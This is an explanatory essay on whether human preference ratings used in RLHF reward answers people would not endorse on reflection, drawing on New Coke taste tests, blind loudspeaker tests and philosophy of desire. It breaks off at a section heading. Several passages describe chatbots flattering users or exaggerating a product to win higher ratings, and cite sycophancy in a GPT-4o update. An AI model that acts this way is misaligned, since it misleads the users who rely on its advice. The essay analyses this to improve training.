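# Whether user preference ratings reward choices people would not endorse on reflection

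## What does a preference rating measure, and how does it become a training signal?

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude ask people which answers they prefer, then use these preferences to train new models and choose which ones to release. The practice began because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers is better. They may not stand by that choice later, however.

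Suppose a woman wants a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture standard. A shop's chatbot cheerfully tells her that a certain set will suit her perfectly. She gives the conversation five stars, buys the set, and finds at home that it does not display 8K. When the shop asks her to rate the conversation again, she gives it two stars. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in which buyers rated a chatbot before and after learning whether the product met their requirement.

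Both of her scores are *preference ratings*, which are judgements of liking used as data. A preference rating can be a score like hers, a choice between two options, or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Her five stars are an *immediate rating*, given at the end of the interaction, before she knew its consequences. Her two stars are a *hindsight rating*, which a rater gives after seeing a real or simulated outcome. *Reflective endorsement* is the approval she would still give after learning the relevant facts and consequences and thinking the matter over.

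Nobody observes reflective endorsement directly. A hindsight rating is usually closer to it than an immediate rating, but still isn't the same thing. A shopper who gives a chatbot two stars just after unpacking the wrong television knows the main fact but has hardly begun to think about it. She may be angrier than she will be in a week, or she may blame the chatbot for an error in the shop's product data. Her rating is only evidence of what she would endorse on reflection, though fairly good evidence in this case.

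### Why a rating and a later judgement can differ

Liang and colleagues describe how missing information can distort ratings of advice. People who rate advice are partly predicting how things will turn out if they follow it, and the adviser has just given them much of the information they use to make that prediction. A chatbot that exaggerates a television's good points can therefore get a higher rating from a shopper who lacks the facts, while leading them to a worse purchase.

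A rater can also know every relevant fact about an answer and still judge from too small a sample. Suppose the television is fine, and she gave five stars because she liked the chatbot's bubbly manner. She had seen only three minutes of it, and could not have known from that first conversation whether it would grate by the fortieth. OpenAI explained a faulty ChatGPT update in a similar way in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with the chatbot evolve over time.

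She may instead have acted on *a passing desire that she does not approve of*. Late in the evening, tired of comparing screens, she wanted somebody to tell her that the expensive set was a sensible choice, and the chatbot did. She knew the price and the features, but on reflection she would reject the wish to be reassured. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between shallow preferences, which operate only in specific instances, and values, which are deeper principles that guide a person across situations. This distinction is hard for anyone else to apply to her. The researchers found that users gave more thumbs-up to conversations with a potential to weaken their own judgement, but allowed that this might reflect a robust human desire to defer, in which case the desire would not be a passing one.

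Finally, her *preferences may change afterwards*. Suppose that two years later she has lost interest in films and thinks any large television is a waste of money. She would no longer give the advice five stars, but it met the standards she held when she asked for it, and her original rating correctly recorded that.

This is why only missing facts, a small sample and a disowned desire suggest that the rating was mistaken. In those cases, she bases her later judgement on something she already cared about when she gave the rating. She wanted 8K, was going to use the assistant for months, and already disliked being flattered into spending. If her preferences change, she judges the old rating by a new standard, one she wasn't trying to meet when she gave it.

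These cases can be hard to tell apart. Someone who comes to dislike large televisions after living with one may have changed her preferences or discovered what she liked all along. The case is harder when the assistant itself causes the change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses *reflective endorsement* in a different sense, to mean a person's support for a whole course of events, judged by the preferences she holds at the end of it. This test usefully accounts for preference change, but on its own it would pass a chatbot that talked the shopper out of caring about resolution, since she would end up content with the set. Whether approval comes early or late, it is weak evidence that a product was good if the product itself caused the approval.

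Two ratings alone can't show why the second is lower. To interpret the drop, one has to know whether, between the ratings, the rater learned something, used the product longer, or thought again, or whether the rater's preferences changed somewhat.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

The best-known route from preference ratings to a changed model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score: the model produces something, a score comes back, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, takes the recipe for OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022 as the standard one. Before any ratings enter, developers take a model that merely continues text and train it on example questions and answers, some 10,000 of them in the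 early recipe, until it responds like an assistant. Then come the steps that involve preferences:

1. **People compare answers.** The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person marks which is better. Some early work at Anthropic let raters use an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, but the training reduced each mark to a plain win or loss.
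2. **Developers fit a reward model.** This is a second language model, altered so that it returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. Developers adjust it until the answers that people chose tend to get higher numbers than the answers they rejected. InstructGPT's reward model drew on 33,000 prompts.
3. **The assistant trains against the reward model.** It writes answers to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and the procedure shifts the assistant towards whatever scored well. No person reads these answers.

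The last step needs a brake, because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement and becomes unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its *base policy*, the distribution over answers that it had before preference training began. In symbols, they maximise

average reward − β × KL(assistant, base policy),

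where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and β sets the price of moving. A large β keeps the assistant close to its starting point, and a small β lets it chase reward.

Lambert points out that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct, only better than the alternative, which may also be wrong. The standard set-up also ends with the answer. In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation and the consequences affect later rewards, but in standard RLHF the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the assistant wrote, and one number covers the whole reply. If the shopper's television arrives without 8K, that doesn't affect the reward unless somebody includes it in the rating.

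### What the reward number means

To fit a reward model, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score, r, and sets

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is chosen is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising the average of −ln sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all comparisons.

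One can also run the formula backwards. Dividing the probability that A wins by the probability that B wins leaves e^(r_A − r_B), so the gap in reward is the natural logarithm of the odds:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Suppose 55 per cent of raters prefer the cheerful answer about the television and 45 per cent prefer a plainer one. The gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. A 75 per cent majority implies a gap of about 1.10, and a 99 per cent majority about 4.60.

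These numbers measure how reliably people choose A, not how much the choice matters to them. A tidy layout earns a large reward gap if nearly every rater slightly prefers it, while an answer that would cost some raters their savings earns no gap if raters split evenly over it. Similarly, the formula returns 0.20 for the 55 per cent preference whether all the raters are close to indifferent or 55 in a hundred feel strongly one way and 45 strongly the other.

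The scores also have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to every answer's score changes none of the predicted choices, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, adds that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt and still be undetectable in the data. A reward model therefore cannot learn from comparisons alone that both answers to a question were bad. Single scores cannot represent circular preferences either, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but Lambert notes that measured preferences may well lack a consistent order in complicated settings.

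The textbook treats the formula as a local approximation and says explicitly that it does not imply human values can be reduced to a single number. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and disputes that preferences adequately represent human values. It proposes that assistants should meet standards that suit their social role and are negotiated by the people affected. On that view, training should not aim at the shopper's rating, even if the shopper were better informed.

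### Paid raters, thumbs, votes and clicks

"Human feedback" covers several sorts of data, and they come from people in quite different positions.

*Paid raters* compare answers for a wage, usually through a contractor, and follow long written instructions about what should count as better. Lambert describes a modest contract as costing about half a million dollars, with batches of data arriving weekly over some six weeks. The instructions lead raters to take some of the care that a hurried user would not, but they also make it less clear what the rating measures, since it is an open question whether raters apply the instructions or their own tastes. Paid raters also don't act on the advice they judge, so a rater who prefers the cheerful advice won't be the one who buys the television. Lambert reports a suggestion, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, that the person who writes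 a prompt should perhaps not judge the answers. The worry is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating a user where accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) traced it in part to human preference ratings.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users who have a real question and something at stake in the answer. Users rate one answer at a time, with no alternative beside it, and only some choose to rate at all. The ratings also tend to come early. The shopper, for example, can press thumbs-up before she has left the chat window.

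Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is a public website that collects *anonymous side-by-side votes*. Visitors put a question to two unnamed models and pick the better reply or declare a tie. This is a *blind test*, meaning the judge does not know which model is which, so a company's reputation cannot sway the vote. Blinding does not correct for missing facts or a small sample. ChatGPT has also asked some users to choose between two answers. Lambert reproduces a pair from his own use that are so similar in content that the choice between them could hardly carry much information.

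Analysts can infer what users like from clicks and other behaviour, such as time on a page, a closed tab or a repeated question. These are not preference ratings in the strict sense, because nobody has stated a judgement. Someone who asks the same question twice may have found the first answer useless, or so interesting that she wanted more.

Companies mix these sources. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures in the small live trials the company runs before releasing a model. Whatever the mix, most training data is close to an immediate rating, since most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, according to the 2026 paper by Sharma and colleagues.

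### Ratings among other signals

Developers now train models on *checkable tasks* as well as preference ratings. In these tasks, a program can verify the result, such as whether a sum is correct or whether every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Lambert's example of a fully open recipe, Tülu 3 from 2024, combined about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and about 10,000 checkable prompts. Later recipes for reasoning models devoted a much larger share of computing to checkable tasks.

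*AI feedback* replaces the human judge with a model. In Anthropic's version, Constitutional AI, a model reads two answers and a principle from a written list, then picks the answer that better fits the principle. RLHF then proceeds as usual, using those choices. Anthropic calls its current list, the constitution for Claude, a crucial part of its training process, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) reports that the company uses it to generate rankings of responses, among other data. Other developers have a model grade answers against a checklist written for the particular prompt. Written principles at least let people think about what makes a good answer in advance, rather than while being pleased by one.

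OpenAI says it combines weighted reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published specification of model behaviour, and liked by users. Human preference data is still used. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning, and Lambert writes that leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. The amounts of human and AI preference data used to train the latest models are not public.

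## What did blind taste tests and other consumer tests show?

Food and drink companies collected preference ratings on a large scale long before anyone trained a chatbot on them. In the early 1980s, the Coca-Cola Company ran taste tests with nearly 200,000 people. Most preferred a new recipe to the old one, so the company made the switch, but it brought the old recipe back 79 days later. Critics have since faulted the tests because tasters drank too little, couldn't see the label, or weren't asked whether they would mind losing the original. Each fault calls for a different remedy, so they are worth checking separately.

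### The Pepsi Challenge

Coca-Cola's trouble started in the 1970s, when Pepsi began advertising with blind taste tests in shopping centres. Shoppers tasted Pepsi and Coca-Cola from plain cups and picked a favourite, and a Pepsi representative then revealed which brand it was. Pepsi invariably won, "at least on camera", according to Time's 1985 article *Fiddling with the Real Thing*.

*Big Launches are Hard to Predict* (Kohavi, 2024), drawing on Thomas Oliver's book about New Coke, reports that Pepsi led by only 52 per cent to 48. The letters on the cups may explain part of that lead. Pepsi's cup often carried an M and Coca-Cola's a Q, and Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks (1983) found that the label on a cup could sway which cola people preferred. But Coca-Cola could hardly dismiss the result, because Pepsi had won other blind tests by 10 to 15 points.

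Coca-Cola's share of the American market also slipped, from 22.5 to 21.7 per cent in 1984, when Pepsi had 18.8 per cent. Pepsi edged ahead in supermarkets late that year. Coca-Cola advertised more than Pepsi, charged competitive prices and was sold in more places. Its head of market research, Roy Stout, argued that with so little sign of any other cause, the company had to start questioning the taste.

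### What Coca-Cola's tests measured

Coca-Cola's research took four years. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Coke Fans in a Fizz Over New Formula*, published in May 1985, the company surveyed more than 190,000 consumers in 25 cities. In blind tests, 55 per cent preferred the new, slightly sweeter recipe and 45 per cent the old one. When tasters knew they were drinking Coke, 61 per cent chose the new one. Kohavi reports that the new recipe also beat Pepsi by six to eight points, and that people who had previously picked Pepsi over Coke by about 70 to 30 now split evenly.

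Chance can't explain the 55 per cent. The company also tested earlier versions, so not all of the 190,000 tasters would have tried the final recipe, but even with 30,000 the sampling error would be only about half a percentage point either way. The result was probably an accurate measure of which sample people liked better on the day.

Like any count of choices, however, the test didn't measure how much the 45 per cent who picked the old drink cared. This mattered because Coca-Cola was going to withdraw that drink. It would matter little to a shop that stocks both, since everyone can have the one they like.

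In 1982, according to The Branding Journal's *New Coke*, Coca-Cola showed mock advertisements to 2,000 people in ten cities and asked whether they would try a new Coke, switch to it or be upset. The results suggested that 10 to 12 per cent of Coke drinkers would be unhappy and that half of those would eventually accept the change. Loyal drinkers showed much stronger opposition in focus groups, but the researchers attributed this to a minority.

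### Seventy-nine days in 1985

Coca-Cola announced its first change of formula in 99 years on 23 April 1985 and stopped making the old recipe the same week. Time's *All Afizz Over the New Coke* reported in June that May sales were 8 per cent higher than a year earlier, double the normal growth. The company claimed that 120 million Americans had tried the new drink and that 75 per cent of them would buy it again. These were Coca-Cola's own numbers, and some of the May sales were of old Coke still on the shelves, but they don't suggest that the new drink failed immediately.

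The complaints still grew. By June, Coca-Cola's hotline was taking 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change, according to *New Coke*, the company's own history of the episode. A man in San Antonio drove to a bottler and bought $1,000 worth of the old drink. Others filled their basements with it. On 11 July the company announced that the original would return as Coca-Cola Classic, and the hotline received 31,600 calls in two days.

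Later sales are better evidence than the calls, because callers select themselves and shoppers could now choose between the two drinks. In October Coca-Cola confirmed that Classic was ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *Classic Coke Is Outselling New Coke* quoted an analyst, David Goldman, who said the company had told him the split was 70 to 30, though he suspected it was 80 to 20. A trade survey reported in Time's *A Flat Year for Coke* found Classic far ahead in seven of ten markets. New Coke's share of the American market shrank to about 3 per cent, and the company renamed it Coke II in 1990 and dropped it in 2002. The Los Angeles Times (1995) noted that Classic had outsold Pepsi every year since 1986.

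| Comparison | Did people know the brand? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pepsi Challenge | No | Pepsi 52, Coca-Cola 48 |
| New recipe against old, before launch | No | New 55, old 45 |
| New recipe against old, before launch | Yes, told it was Coke | New 61, old 39 |
| New Coke against Pepsi, after launch | No | New Coke ahead |
| New Coke against Pepsi, after launch | Yes | Pepsi far ahead |
| US sales, autumn 1985 | Yes | Classic 70, New Coke 30 (analyst's account) |

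A good explanation has to cover both the protest and these later sales, and preferably the early success too.

### Does a sip favour the sweeter drink?

Malcolm Gladwell made this explanation famous in his book *Blink* (2005), where he argued that extra sweetness is pleasant in the first mouthful but cloying by the bottom of the can. Carol Dollard, who had worked on product development at Pepsi, told him that she had often seen a sip test give one result and a home-use test, in which people consume normal amounts of a product at home over days or weeks, give the opposite. Coca-Cola had used a similar argument, "One sip is not enough", to defend itself against the Pepsi Challenge.

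Laboratory studies support the idea that what people prefer after a taste can differ from what they prefer when eating more. Lucas and Bellisle (1987), in *The Measurement of Food Preferences in Humans*, had people taste and spit out a dairy food sweetened to different degrees, and on other occasions let them eat as much as they liked. The version people preferred when only tasting tended to be sweeter than the version they ate most of. Zandstra and colleagues (1999), in *Laboratory Hedonic Ratings as Predictors of Consumption*, found that ratings of yogurt after a taste were a worse predictor of how much people ate than ratings after a proper helping.

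Part of the reason is that a food becomes less pleasant as people eat it, while other foods keep most of their appeal. Barbara Rolls and colleagues showed in 1981 that people offered sandwiches with four different fillings in turn ate about a third more than people offered the same filling each time. A taster who takes one mouthful doesn't eat enough for the food to become less pleasant.

Boredom also builds up from one meal to the next. In *Effects of Variety and Repeated In-Home Consumption on Product Acceptance* (2000), Zandstra, de Graaf and van Trijp gave 105 people a meat sauce to eat at dinner at home once a week for ten weeks. Of these, 45 got the same flavour every time, 30 got three flavours in an order the researchers set, and 30 chose among the three. Those who ate a single flavour grew the most bored and their liking fell steeply, while those who chose for themselves grew the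 least bored. Even an accurate rating in the first week would have been a poor guide to how much people liked the sauce in the tenth.

Asking tasters to imagine drinking the product every day doesn't seem to replace having them do it. In *Predicting a Changing Taste* (1992), Kahneman and Snell asked people to predict how their liking for a food and a piece of music would change with daily repetition, then had them eat the food and listen to the music daily for about a week. The predictions bore almost no relation to how their liking actually changed.

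None of this shows that people tired of New Coke as they drank more of it. Kohavi describes a home-use test that Coca-Cola ran during its research. The company sent two cases of a trial recipe, in ordinary Coke bottles, to each of 200 households of heavy soft-drink users, telling them only that it had been "processed differently". The households overwhelmingly approved. This undermines the popular story that the company relied only on sip tests, but it doesn't settle whether people tired of New Coke, because the recipe was apparently an earlier one than the drink that went on sale, and the households had no old Coke alongside it to compare.

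Later evidence also counts against the sip explanation. Three-quarters of the people who tried New Coke told the company that they would buy it again, and many of them had presumably drunk a whole can. Pepsi, which was also sweeter than old Coke, was gaining in supermarkets, where people buy drinks to take home. It should have struggled there if that degree of sweetness put people off over a full can. The best evidence for the sip explanation is the complaints. An anthropologist in Cincinnati told Time that the new drink was too sweet and tasted like Pepsi. But she knew that the company had changed it, and people who know that may taste the change more strongly. Another caller complained that it was almost flat, although the president of Coca-Cola USA insisted that the carbonation was identical.

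Tasters can overrate sweetness when they try just a small sample, but we can only guess whether they did so here. A home-use test of the final recipe against the old one, in unlabelled cans, would have answered the question, though neither Kohavi nor the company describes one.

### Did hiding the label hide something people valued?

Blind tests hide the brand so that it doesn't distract from the taste, but some of Coca-Cola's customers may have regarded the brand as part of what they were buying.

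There is good evidence that the brand name affects how people respond to cola. In *Neural Correlates of Behavioral Preference for Culturally Familiar Drinks*, McClure and colleagues (2004) offered people two cups of Coke. One cup had a Coke label, and the drinkers knew only that the other held either Coke or Pepsi. They strongly preferred the labelled cup. When the researchers repeated the test with Pepsi, the label made little difference. *The Sense and Nonsense of Consumer Product Testing* (Raghubir, Tyebjee and Lin, 2009) starts from the observation that what people see can affect what they taste without their realising it.

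Coca-Cola's results after the launch fit this. Kohavi reports that Stout kept testing, and that New Coke still beat Pepsi when tasters couldn't see the brands but lost overwhelmingly when they could. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* asked 100 cola drinkers for their favourite, and only two named New Coke. When the same people tried the colas blind, New Coke narrowly came first, and many were angry to learn what they had picked.

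Relying on labelled tests instead of blind ones would have made the company more confident in its mistake, though. Before the launch, telling tasters that they were drinking Coke raised the share who preferred the new recipe from 55 to 61 per cent.

The most likely explanation for these conflicting results is that the name "Coke" meant different things before and after April 1985. In the earlier tests, it applied to both samples, and tasters could assume that the drink they knew would still be sold. After the announcement, New Coke was the drink that had replaced the original. A Californian who had drunk Coke for more than 40 years told the Los Angeles Times that changing it was like tearing down the Statue of Liberty. She was reacting to news of the change, which tasting a sample could not have conveyed, whether or not it was labeled.

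This may also explain why Classic outsold New Coke once both were available. Classic had the history, and New Coke had been a national joke for weeks. Regional sales support this explanation. The company's spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that Classic was strong in the South, where Coca-Cola began, while New Coke did well in the Northeast and West and outsold Classic by two to one in Canada. If the new recipe became unpleasant halfway through a can, it should have sold poorly in Canada too. Some of Classic's American lead, however, came from New Coke's limited availability. McDonald's quickly switched its restaurants back to the original, so many customers could not choose between the two.

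### Did anyone ask about losing the old drink?

Snopes, a fact-checking site, blames secrecy. It says Coca-Cola never asked tasters the most important question, how they would feel if the new cola replaced the old one, because asking would have revealed the plan.

This is half right. The 1982 survey did ask whether people would be upset by a change, and at least some tasters were asked whether they would drink a Coke made to the new recipe. According to a retelling in Damn Interesting's *The American Gustation Crisis of 1985*, about 11 per cent were hostile to the idea, including some who had preferred the new flavour when they tasted it blind. So the company had a warning that people could like a drink better and still object to the switch. But it seems not to have asked its tasters about the actual plan, which was to stop selling the old drink.

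People can value a thing much more when they would be losing it than when they would be gaining it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), gave coffee mugs to some participants and asked how much money they would need to give them up. The median answer was $7.12. Other participants, who had no mug, chose between a mug and cash at each price, and typically valued the mug at $3.12. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but only the owners would be giving something up. A taster choosing between two cups is in the position of the participants without mugs, while a customer who hears that her usual drink is being discontinued is closer to an owner.

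Robert Schindler described another limit of the private survey in *The Real Lesson of New Coke* (1992). A survey records what each person thinks alone, but customers talk to each other. In the focus groups, a few angry people turned others against the change. Coca-Cola's researchers treated this as contamination and corrected for it. Schindler argued that it was a useful forecast, because the same thing happened across the country once newspapers and television took up the story. The company estimated that 96 per cent of Americans knew about the new taste by June. Its president, Donald Keough, later recalled overhearing a man at his country club say that he liked New Coke but refused to let Coca-Cola know.

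The timing supports Schindler. People bought the drink readily in May, but sales levelled off in mid-June after weeks of protest, although the recipe had barely changed. The company's spokesman, Carlton Curtis, came to believe that callers were more upset about losing the old drink than about the taste of the new one. Gay Mullins, who led the best-known protest group and had spent tens of thousands of dollars on the campaign, repeatedly failed to tell the two drinks apart in a *Seattle Times* test, according to *Campaigner can't tell difference*, an agency report from the time on Papers Past.

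Mullins's inability to pick the old drink out of a row of cups should have made him reconsider if he was fighting for its taste, but it was irrelevant if he wanted the company to leave an old product alone. He had complained that the new drink was sweeter and flatter, so at least part of his case was about taste.

Anger at the loss accounts for the protest better than either of the other explanations. It can't account for the later sales on its own, because from July nobody was losing anything. People could still buy the drink that won the taste tests, but most chose Classic.

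### Comparing side by side

Every taster in the main cola tests had two cups to compare, while people at home usually have one drink. The psychologist Christopher Hsee has shown that switching between judging options side by side and judging them one at a time can by itself reverse a preference.

In a 1996 paper, Hsee asked students to imagine buying a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both would pay $27 on average for the torn dictionary and $19 for the like-new one. Students who saw only one would pay $20 for the torn dictionary and $24 for the like-new one.

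Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to judge without a comparison. A student who sees only one dictionary doesn't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but can easily see whether the cover is torn. Seeing two dictionaries side by side makes the number of entries easier to judge, so students give it more weight.

The side-by-side judgement is arguably the better one here, since someone who uses the dictionary for years will be glad of the extra entries. But a comparison can also draw attention to a difference that the owner will never notice. In *Distinction Bias* (2004), Hsee and Zhang argued that people comparing options overestimate how much the difference between them will affect their happiness with whichever one they get. Two televisions in a shop may differ visibly in brightness, but the buyer takes one home and has nothing to compare it with.

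Tasting colas side by side could easily exaggerate the difference between them. A sip of the old recipe makes the next sip of the new one seem sweeter, but the difference is hard to detect when people drink the new one alone. In 1998 Joel Dubow and Nancy Childs mixed Coca-Cola Classic and Coke II in varying proportions and found that most tasters missed small steps between them, which suggests that Coca-Cola could have changed the recipe gradually without anyone noticing. The 55 to 45 result may therefore have measured a difference that people could taste in the test but that mattered little at home. That would make the new recipe's advantage smaller than it looked, though it would not by itself explain why people turned against it.

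Paid raters who compare two chatbot answers are like people in a taste test, while a user who sees only one answer is like someone having a drink in the ordinary way. Comparing answers can help raters notice that one has left out something important, which a user reading it alone might miss, but it can just as easily make them care about a slightly neater layout.

### When hiding the brand helps

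The Coca-Cola story might suggest that testers should always show people the label. Loudspeakers are a good counterexample.

In *Hearing Is Believing vs. Believing Is Hearing* (1994), Floyd Toole and Sean Olive of the audio equipment company Harman asked 40 Harman employees to rate four loudspeakers while listening to several pieces of music. Two were large, expensive Harman models that were nearly identical. The third was a small, cheap, plastic Harman model, and the fourth was a large, expensive model from a competitor that critics had praised. The employees rated all four twice, once with the loudspeakers in view and once with them hidden behind a screen.

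The employees rated the two big Harman loudspeakers markedly higher when they could see them than when they listened blind. They rated the little plastic system below the competitor's model when they could see both, but slightly above it when a screen hid them. Loyalty to the company can't have been the only influence, since it should have helped the plastic system as well. Size, price and materials seem to have mattered too.

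Seeing the loudspeakers also made people's ratings less sensitive to the sound itself. A loudspeaker's sound changes with its position in the room, and how well it performs can depend on the music. The ratings reflected these differences much less in the sighted test than in the blind test, as if the listeners had largely made up their minds already.

An owner sees her loudspeakers every day, so if a handsome cabinet makes her enjoy the music more, a sighted test might predict her enjoyment better than a blind one. But before paying for a more expensive model, she would probably want to know if it sounds no better, and a blind test lets her find out while leaving her free to buy it for its looks.

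### Is blinding the problem?

A blind test leaves out whatever the tester hides, and whether that is a mistake depends on whether the person would want it to count after thinking it over. Most people shopping for good sound would be embarrassed to learn that they had been rating the size of the loudspeaker's box, so a blind test can correct their judgement. But many Coke drinkers knew that they cared about the drink's history, and some still cared after a blind test had gone against them.

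In 1985, labelled tests favoured Coca-Cola's new recipe even more than blind tests did, so blinding did less damage than people often assume. The company's larger mistake was to treat a narrow preference between two samples as sufficient reason to withdraw one of them. More tasters or more careful tasting would not have helped with that. Asking people to justify their choice has its own risk, since experiments with jams and posters suggest that giving reasons can change what people prefer.

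The small portion and the side-by-side cups are more general sources of error, and they would have remained even if Coca-Cola had kept both drinks on sale. They matter most when people tire of a product as they use it, or when the quality that wins the comparison is barely noticeable afterwards. Anonymous votes on chatbot answers also rely on small samples compared side by side.

Coca-Cola could have run a better test by sending each household unlabelled cans of either the old or the new recipe for several weeks, then asking them to rate the drink. It could then have told the same people that it planned to withdraw the old drink, let them discuss this together, and taken their anger seriously. This would have cost far more per person than a sip in a shopping centre, but it would have needed fewer than 190,000 people.

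## Is a considered judgement a better guide than a quick one?

Giving raters more time and information is only worthwhile if they judge better as a result. They usually do, probably. But psychologists have also found that some people who thought harder about a choice ended up less happy with it, and philosophers disagree about why a person's considered view should take priority over her first one at all.

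### Desires about desires

A person can disapprove of what she wants. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared drug addicts who share a craving but feel differently about it. One hates the craving and fights it without success. Another is content to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded. Both have a *first-order desire* for the drug, but they differ in their *second-order desires*, which are desires about what to desire.

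Frankfurt cared most about one kind of second-order desire, which is wanting a particular desire to be the one you act on. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting to act on it. The reluctant addict wants not to act on his craving. When he takes the drug anyway, his behaviour accurately reflects the craving but not what he wants for himself.

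The television shopper's five stars are the same kind of record if she gave them for reassurance that she disliked wanting.

Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it isn't obvious why it should take priority over the others. Appealing to a third-order desire only postpones the question. Frankfurt had said that people can end the regress by identifying decisively with one of their desires. That describes how people stop doubting, but they can settle on the wrong desire. Someone whose parents taught her that rest is laziness may wrongly disapprove of her own wish for a day off. Disapproval of a desire is a reason to distrust a rating based on it, but the disapproval needs checking too.

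### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed checking a desire by exposing it to facts, a process he called "cognitive psychotherapy". The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the moments when it matters, and nobody praises or blames her for what she wants. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child. If he reminded himself, each time he met a dog, how rarely they bite, his fear might fade, in which case it was irrational in Brandt's sense. The same facts would make little difference if he simply preferred cats.

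Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves the familiar comfort of a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk, being hard to digest, will make him feel worse. Railton imagines a version of him, Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything about Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even though he craves milk.

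Railton asked what Lonnie-Plus would want *Lonnie* to want, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would want for himself. The distinction matters because someone who knows everything has unusual needs. Lonnie-Plus doesn't need a doctor's advice, for example, but he would want Lonnie to get some.

These *full-information accounts* explain why a television without 8K was a bad buy for someone who wanted 8K, without imposing anyone else's standards on her. No experiment can test them directly, because nobody has full information. But experiments can test whether people change their choices when they get a second look, and whether they are better off for it.

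### When people correct themselves

The statistician Leonard Savage once corrected a choice of his own in print. He had helped to found modern decision theory, and under one of its rules people should compare two gambles only on the outcomes where they differ. The economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles that led Savage to break this rule. Savage then wrote them out as a lottery with 100 tickets:

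| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage preferred gamble 1, a certain $500,000, to gamble 2. He also preferred gamble 4 to gamble 3, as it offers a prize five times larger at nearly the same odds. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in both gambles of each pair, so they give him no reason to prefer either. On the other eleven tickets, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. Anyone who follows the rule and prefers 1 to 2 must therefore prefer 3 to 4. Savage switched to 3 and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there had been no error, because certainty can be worth something in itself.

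Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would agree with Savage. They showed 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, six rules about choosing between lotteries, which were represented by coloured circles. One rule was that if you pick black from black, grey and white, you should also pick black when only black and grey are on offer. Participants accepted a rule by letting it make a choice for them, with real money at stake. Between 82 and 90 per cent accepted each rule. Only about one in ten accepted reversed versions of the rules, which suggests that participants weren't just agreeing to everything.

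Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had selected because people tend to break the rules on them. In one example, black offers a 20 per cent chance of $10, grey a 40 per cent chance of $6, and white a 20 per cent chance of $7. White is a worse version of black, but it can make black look good, so someone may pick black from all three and then grey when white is gone. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

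Finally, the researchers showed participants each case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. Participants could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. In 47 per cent of cases they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13 per cent they dropped the rule, and in 37 per cent they left the conflict unresolved.

This is decent evidence that people see some of their own quick choices as mistakes. The researchers took care not to favour one way of resolving a conflict, but people may still take a screen that points out an inconsistency as a hint to remove it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, describes the methods in this field as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online version, in which people who scored lower on a test of careful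 thinking were more likely to change their choices to fit the rule. They may have been correcting careless mistakes or accepting the rule without much thought.

The rules also concern only consistency, so a participant can resolve the conflict in the example by taking black both times or grey both times. Someone who saw only her original choices couldn't tell which she would settle on.

### Films for tonight and films for later

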